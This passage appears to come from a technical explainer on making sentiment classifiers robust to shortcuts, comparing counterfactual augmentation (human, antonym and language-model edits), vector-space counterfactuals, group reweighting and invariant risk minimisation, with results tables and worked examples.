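| 8,506 | 92.63 | 97.34 | 95.22 | 89.73 | 81.28 | 91.96 | 93.94 |

The first 2,203 edits raised average accuracy on SST-2, Twitter, Amazon and Yelp from 88.3% to 89.4%. With almost four times as many edits, the average was 89.2%, although accuracy on the contrast set rose by another 2.4 points. The additional edits may have mostly repeated the same kinds of change, or the model may have been adapting to the editors' style. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

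*CORE* provides independent evidence that the human edits are repetitive. It plotted how strongly each word predicts the label in different sets of edited reviews, and several words in the crowd's revisions predicted the label much more strongly than any word in its own automatic edits. So the critics seem to be right that the human edits are limited, but not that they are ineffective. A few thousand edited sentences help, and after that it is probably better to collect different kinds of edits than more of the same.

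### Replacing opinion words with antonyms

Wang and Culotta edited the reviews with a program and a dictionary instead of crowd workers. The program looks up antonyms for each word in a list of opinion words and keeps only those whose weight in the original classifier has the opposite sign. If a word has no suitable antonym, the program tries the antonyms of its synonyms. It then replaces every listed word in a review with an antonym and reverses the review's label. The table shows the accuracy of a word-count classifier trained on the 1,707 full reviews and the edited versions.

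| Source of edited reviews | IMDB (%) | Revised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Antonyms of 32 words found automatically | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Antonyms of 65 words a person chose from the most heavily weighted | 76.0 | 81.8 |
| Antonyms of 282 words a person chose from the whole vocabulary | 77.3 | 85.7 |
| Crowd workers | 81.8 | 86.9 |

With 282 words, the dictionary came within 1.2 points of the crowd workers on the revised reviews. Most of the benefit came from about the first hundred words, since rarer words add few new examples. De Raedt and colleagues point out that someone had to go through a vocabulary of 2,388 words to make the full list. At five seconds per word, that would take a little over three hours.

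Antonyms also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by 4.3 to 7.4 points. Wrong labels are a more likely cause than the one Wang and Culotta give, which is the reduced importance of shortcuts that still work on those reviews. The human edits also reduced the importance of shortcuts but did not lower accuracy on ordinary reviews. Howard and colleagues give an example of a wrong label. A favourable remark begins "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast" and ends with the writer eager to buy the game for another console. The program changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", which made the remark even more favourable, but labelled it negative.

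### Generating edits with language models

Howard and colleagues used a language model to write looser edits. Their program picks out the things a sentence is about, such as "movie" and "plot devices". A version of GPT-2 trained on text with the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence containing those words. In the version of the method that did best on the edited tests, the new sentence also keeps the longest neutral opening of the original.

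With 2,203 generated sentences added, RoBERTa-base scored 94.75% on the revised reviews and 89.99% on the contrast set. It scored lower with the same number of antonym edits (94.17% and 89.41%) and higher with human edits. Compared with human edits, the generated sentences led to the same score on Amazon (91.87%), a score 1.6 points lower on Twitter, and a higher score on SST-2. The SST-2 result deserves less weight because the GPT-2 models had been trained on that dataset, including its test sentences.

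When Howard and colleagues removed the requirement to reuse words from the original, accuracy fell on every test set except ordinary IMDB reviews. This fits the cancellation explanation, because two unrelated sentences share few shortcuts. The result is more surprising because so many of the generated sentences had failed to change sentiment.

*CORE* tries to make the edits more varied. It first searches about eight million sentences from film and Yelp reviews for ones that express the opposite sentiment about something similar. It then gives the words from those sentences to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, along with the original review, four examples and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their crowd workers. In one negative film review, GPT-3 changed "a low class torture" to "a high class torture" without the retrieved words and to "a high class production" with them.

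The classifier was DeBERTa-base, a model similar in size to BERT, fine-tuned on the full IMDB training set plus about 1,700 edited reviews. Sentiment140 is another collection of tweets. The figures are the percentages of texts labeled correctly.

| Added reviews | IMDB | Revised | Contrast set | SST-2 | Sentiment140 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98 | 83.76 | 81.35 | 84.63 | 75.30 | 90.04 |
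| Human edits | 91.30 | 88.54 | 86.68 | 88.19 | 75.77 | 91.31 |
| GPT-3 alone | 91.10 | 86.22 | 83.40 | 88.41 | 75.90 | 92.31 |
| *CORE* | 91.18 | 86.35 | 84.63 | 90.82 | 78.12 | 92.01 |

Human edits did best on the human-edited test sets, and *CORE* did better than human edits on the other sources. That supports the argument for variety, but the Yelp result is weaker evidence because *CORE* took some of its words from Yelp reviews, so that source was not entirely unfamiliar. Even so, GPT-3 did slightly better on Yelp without the retrieved words. The overlap with Yelp doesn't affect the gains on SST-2 and the tweets.

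In a check of 100 of *CORE*'s edited IMDB reviews, 41% had the wrong label. If that rate applies to all the edited reviews, about 700 labels were wrong, which is under 3% of the whole training set. The same error rate would do far more damage if edits made up half of the training set. *CORE* also saves less human work than it appears to, because it trained its search system on the 1,707 human revisions.

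Newer models should make fewer outright mistakes, but they can change words unnecessarily, as GPT-4o-mini did when it turned "never" into "always", and the changed words then don't cancel out. A classifier that treats "never" as a sign of complaint can't learn from such a pair whether that is correct. Anyone generating edits with a current model should therefore compare the two versions word by word and reject unnecessary changes.

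The benefit may also be smaller for newer classifiers. Bae and colleagues' RoBERTa-large model, trained without any edited reviews, came within three points of the augmented BERT on the revised reviews and beat it by more than five points on the originals.

### Making edited examples in vector space

De Raedt and colleagues needed only 16 human edits, or about 80 minutes of work at the crowd workers' pace. They used pretrained models that turn each review into a vector, kept these models fixed, and trained a logistic classifier on the vectors. For eight positive reviews $x_j$ and their negative revisions $x_j'$, they calculated the average change in the vector $\phi$. They then added this change to the vector of every other positive review:

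$$\phi_{\text{new}}(x) = \phi(x) + \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\big(\phi(x_j')-\phi(x_j)\big)$$

Negative reviews had their own average change. Suppose two edits move positive reviews from (4, 1) to (1, 1) and from (3, 6) to (−2, 6). The average change is (−4, 0), so a third positive review at (3, 2) gets a negative counterpart at (−1, 2). The second coordinate, which might represent genre, stays the same, so it can't help separate the pair. Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates, which don't separate sentiment from genre so neatly, and the counterpart doesn't correspond to any text.

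The results below are averages over 50 random samples. The figure before each slash is for the encoder SimCSE-RoBERTa-large and the figure after it is for SRoBERTa-large. "Other sources" is the average accuracy on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp.

| Training data | IMDB (%) | Revised (%) | Other sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,414 originals | 89.6 / 90.7 | 75.7 / 78.8 | 74.6 / 80.6 |
| 1,707 originals and 16 edits, with the edits given more weight | 88.1 / 89.2 | 78.5 / 81.1 | 75.1 / 82.9 |
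| The same, plus 1,691 generated vectors | 86.2 / 88.1 | 84.6 / 85.6 | 78.0 / 83.0 |
| 1,707 originals and antonym edits from 282 words | 83.0 / 85.7 | 85.7 / 89.8 | 76.5 / 75.6 |

The generated vectors improved accuracy on the revised reviews with both encoders. On other sources they helped with SimCSE, but with SRoBERTa they were only 0.1 points better than giving the 16 edits more weight. A classifier trained only on those 16 edits and their originals averaged 83.9% there, though its accuracy varied a lot between samples. The choice of encoder evidently mattered more than the generated vectors, and the simpler weighting is worth trying first.

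Training on antonym edits gave the best results on the revised reviews, but with SRoBERTa it did five points worse on other sources than training on unedited originals. Evaluating the methods only on the revised reviews would therefore have led to choosing the one that generalised worst.

### Reweighting groups of reviews

Training data usually contain some reviews for which the shortcut predicts the wrong label, so another option is to give these reviews more weight. In the invented counts used earlier, 60 negative and 30 positive reviews contained "horror", while 440 negative and 470 positive ones didn't. For each of these four groups to count as much as 250 reviews, each positive review containing "horror" needs a weight of 250/30, or about 8.3, and each negative one needs about 4.2. Negative and positive reviews without the word get weights of about 0.57 and 0.53. "Horror" is then equally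 associated with both labels, and nobody has to write new reviews.

But 30 reviews now make up a quarter of the training signal, so anything peculiar to them strongly affects the classifier. Discarding reviews until every group has 30 avoids the large weights but leaves only 120 of the 1,000 reviews.

A related method, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), trains the classifier $f$ to do as well as possible on whichever group it currently handles worst:

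$$\min_f \max_g L_g(f)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. It requires the tester to know the groups. JTT (Just Train Twice) doesn't. It trains an ordinary classifier, finds the training reviews that it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. Many of them may be reviews that contradict a shortcut. Some will be mislabelled reviews, however, and in IMDB these are common enough to be a concern.

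Ravuru and Srivastava defined the groups by the patterns that UNMASK finds automatically. They balanced the groups and then applied deep feature reweighting, which refits only the last layer of a trained network. Debiasing with the discovered patterns raised accuracy in language inference by up to 12.58 points on the word-overlap test HANS, but it did not help on sentiment.

Reweighting had little chance of helping with UNMASK's IMDB patterns, because they were opinion words. Balancing the groups for "superb" trains the last layer to treat the word as uninformative, when it does indicate sentiment. Reweighting might still help with words that aren't opinions, such as "horror" or an actor's name.

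Hardly any negative IMDB reviews contain a high written score such as "8/10", so there are too few to give more weight to. Deleting written scores from the training reviews is simpler and forces the classifier to learn from the rest of the text.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Balancing groups requires a list of shortcuts. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead requires training data from several environments, which are subsets in which a shortcut is tied to the label with different strengths. It penalises a classifier for using features whose link to the label varies between them. The usual version of the method minimises

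$$\sum_e \Big[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the classifier's score for a review, $R^e$ is its average loss in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The number $w$ multiplies all the scores and always equals 1. The penalty measures how quickly the loss in each environment would change if $w$ moved away from 1. If making the classifier a little more confident would help in one environment and hurt in another, it pays a penalty in both.

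Suppose the only feature is an actor's name, which agrees with the label in 90% of the reviews from one source and 70% from another. If the name has weight $\theta$, the derivative in a source where it agrees with probability $p$ is

$$\theta\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}} - p\right)$$

Ordinary training on equal numbers of reviews from both sources gives the name a weight of 1.39, which means 80% confidence. That is too low for one source and too high for the other, so the derivatives are −0.139 and 0.139, and their squares add up to 0.038. With $\lambda = 100$, the penalty is 3.8. Using the name at this weight reduces the combined loss by only 0.39, which is less than the penalty, so training shrinks the weight to about 0.015. An opinion word that agrees with the label 85% of the time in both sources has no penalty at its best weight, because 85% confidence is correct for both.

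If "horror" is equally associated with negative reviews in every environment, IRM cannot distinguish it from "dull", so dividing the reviews at random does not help. A tester might divide them by year or website, but Grunenwald and colleagues note that earlier work on naturally occurring environments found no consistent advantage over ordinary training. IRM did better when researchers built the environments to differ in a known bias.

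The environments should also have the same share of positive reviews. Suppose "superb" appears in 20% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones in every environment. A review containing "superb" is then positive 80% of the time in an environment where half the reviews are positive, and 94% of the time in one where 80% are positive. IRM would treat the word as unstable even though people use it the same way in both environments. Balancing the labels within each environment before training prevents this.

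### The ActorCorr experiment

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on real film reviews with actors' names as the shortcut. In 5% of the training reviews, they replaced existing names with either Morgan Freeman's, mostly in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler's, mostly in negative ones. The inserted name matched the label every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. They used the same fixed DistilBERT model as in their other experiments and averaged the results over three seeds.

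They tested each classifier on unchanged reviews, reviews with the name that agreed with the label, and reviews with the misleading name. The figures are percentages of reviews classified correctly.

| Training | Unchanged | Agreeing name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 87.0 | 57.4 |
| IRM, $\lambda=100$ | 71.6 | 72.6 | 67.1 |

A misleading name lowered the ordinary classifier's score by 18.5 points and the IRM classifier's by 4.5. But on unchanged reviews, IRM scored 4.3 points lower than the ordinary classifier. If every review is either unchanged or contains a misleading name, IRM scores higher overall only when more than about 31% of them contain one, which would be true of few collections of film reviews.

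Results for other penalties are more mixed. In the next table, "all tests" is the percent accuracy over the three conditions combined. The last two columns show by how many points a misleading name lowers accuracy on negative and on positive reviews.

| Training | All tests | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, $\lambda=10$ | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
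| IRM, $\lambda=25$ | 74.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| IRM, $\lambda=50$ | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, $\lambda=75$ | 72.6 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, $\lambda=100$ | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

With $\lambda=10$, the names mattered somewhat less and accuracy was 0.6 points higher than with ordinary training, but that difference is too small to count as an improvement with three seeds. As the penalty grew, the names mattered less and overall accuracy fell.

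Grunenwald and colleagues summarise the effect of the names by averaging the last two columns. This average is lowest at $\lambda=100$, at 4.9 points, but they warn that it is misleading there because a negative loss partly cancels a positive one. With the strongest penalty, Adam Sandler's name made positive reviews more likely to be labelled correctly, so the classifier was still using the name, but in the opposite direction. The average absolute effect is about 6 points at $\lambda=75$ and 10 at $\lambda=100$, which makes 75 the better setting. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model may associate the two names with sentiment to different degrees, in which case no single penalty would suit both.

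They also varied how many training reviews had an inserted name. With names in 25% of the reviews, a misleading name lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 29.1 points on average. IRM with $\lambda=50$ reduced this drop to 11.5 points and raised accuracy over all the tests from 71.7% to 72.8%. IRM therefore seems most useful when the shortcut is common. However, the ordinary classifier's reliance on names didn't rise steadily with their frequency. The drop was 18.6 points with names in 5% of the reviews and 16.0 points with names in 10%.

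The classifier's low accuracy is a bigger reason for caution. It scored 75.9% on unchanged reviews, about 12 points below the SVM that Maas and colleagues trained on word counts in 2011. A model that classifies sentiment poorly is more likely to depend on names. Grunenwald and colleagues leave full fine-tuning to future work and note that larger networks may be able to satisfy the penalty without becoming more robust.

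### Choosing a method from the failure

If the classifier fails on tweets because it doesn't recognise the slang, labelled tweets or a model with broader pretraining address the problem more directly than edited IMDB reviews, which reuse most of the originals' wording and so teach it few new words. For failures on synonyms, certified training or training on reworded reviews is more suitable.

Augmentation is the best-supported choice when the classifier misses reversed sentiment and the cause is unclear. A first trial with a few dozen human edits, given extra weight in training, takes an afternoon. If accuracy improves on both revised reviews and reviews from other sources, more edits are probably worth paying for. The editors should then concentrate on the kinds of edit the classifier still gets wrong, such as qualified praise or sarcasm, instead of replacing more adjectives.

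A known shortcut, such as the word "horror", takes less work to fix. If at least a few hundred reviews contain the word but have the label it less often appears with, reweighting can use them without any new writing. If only a handful do, the tester can add the word to other reviews with that label, without changing the opinions they express. IRM is worth trying when the tester suspects a shortcut but can't name it, and has reviews from sources that differ in more than their share of positive labels.

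Each of these methods has a setting to choose, such as the number of edits, the weight of a group or the size of $\lambda$. Tuning on ordinary validation reviews will select the setting that leaves the shortcut in use, because the shortcut still works on those reviews. The tester therefore needs a second validation set, separate from the final test, in which the shortcut is absent or reversed. The 245 revised validation reviews from Kaushik and colleagues can be used for reversed sentiment, and a few hundred edited reviews are enough for a single word.
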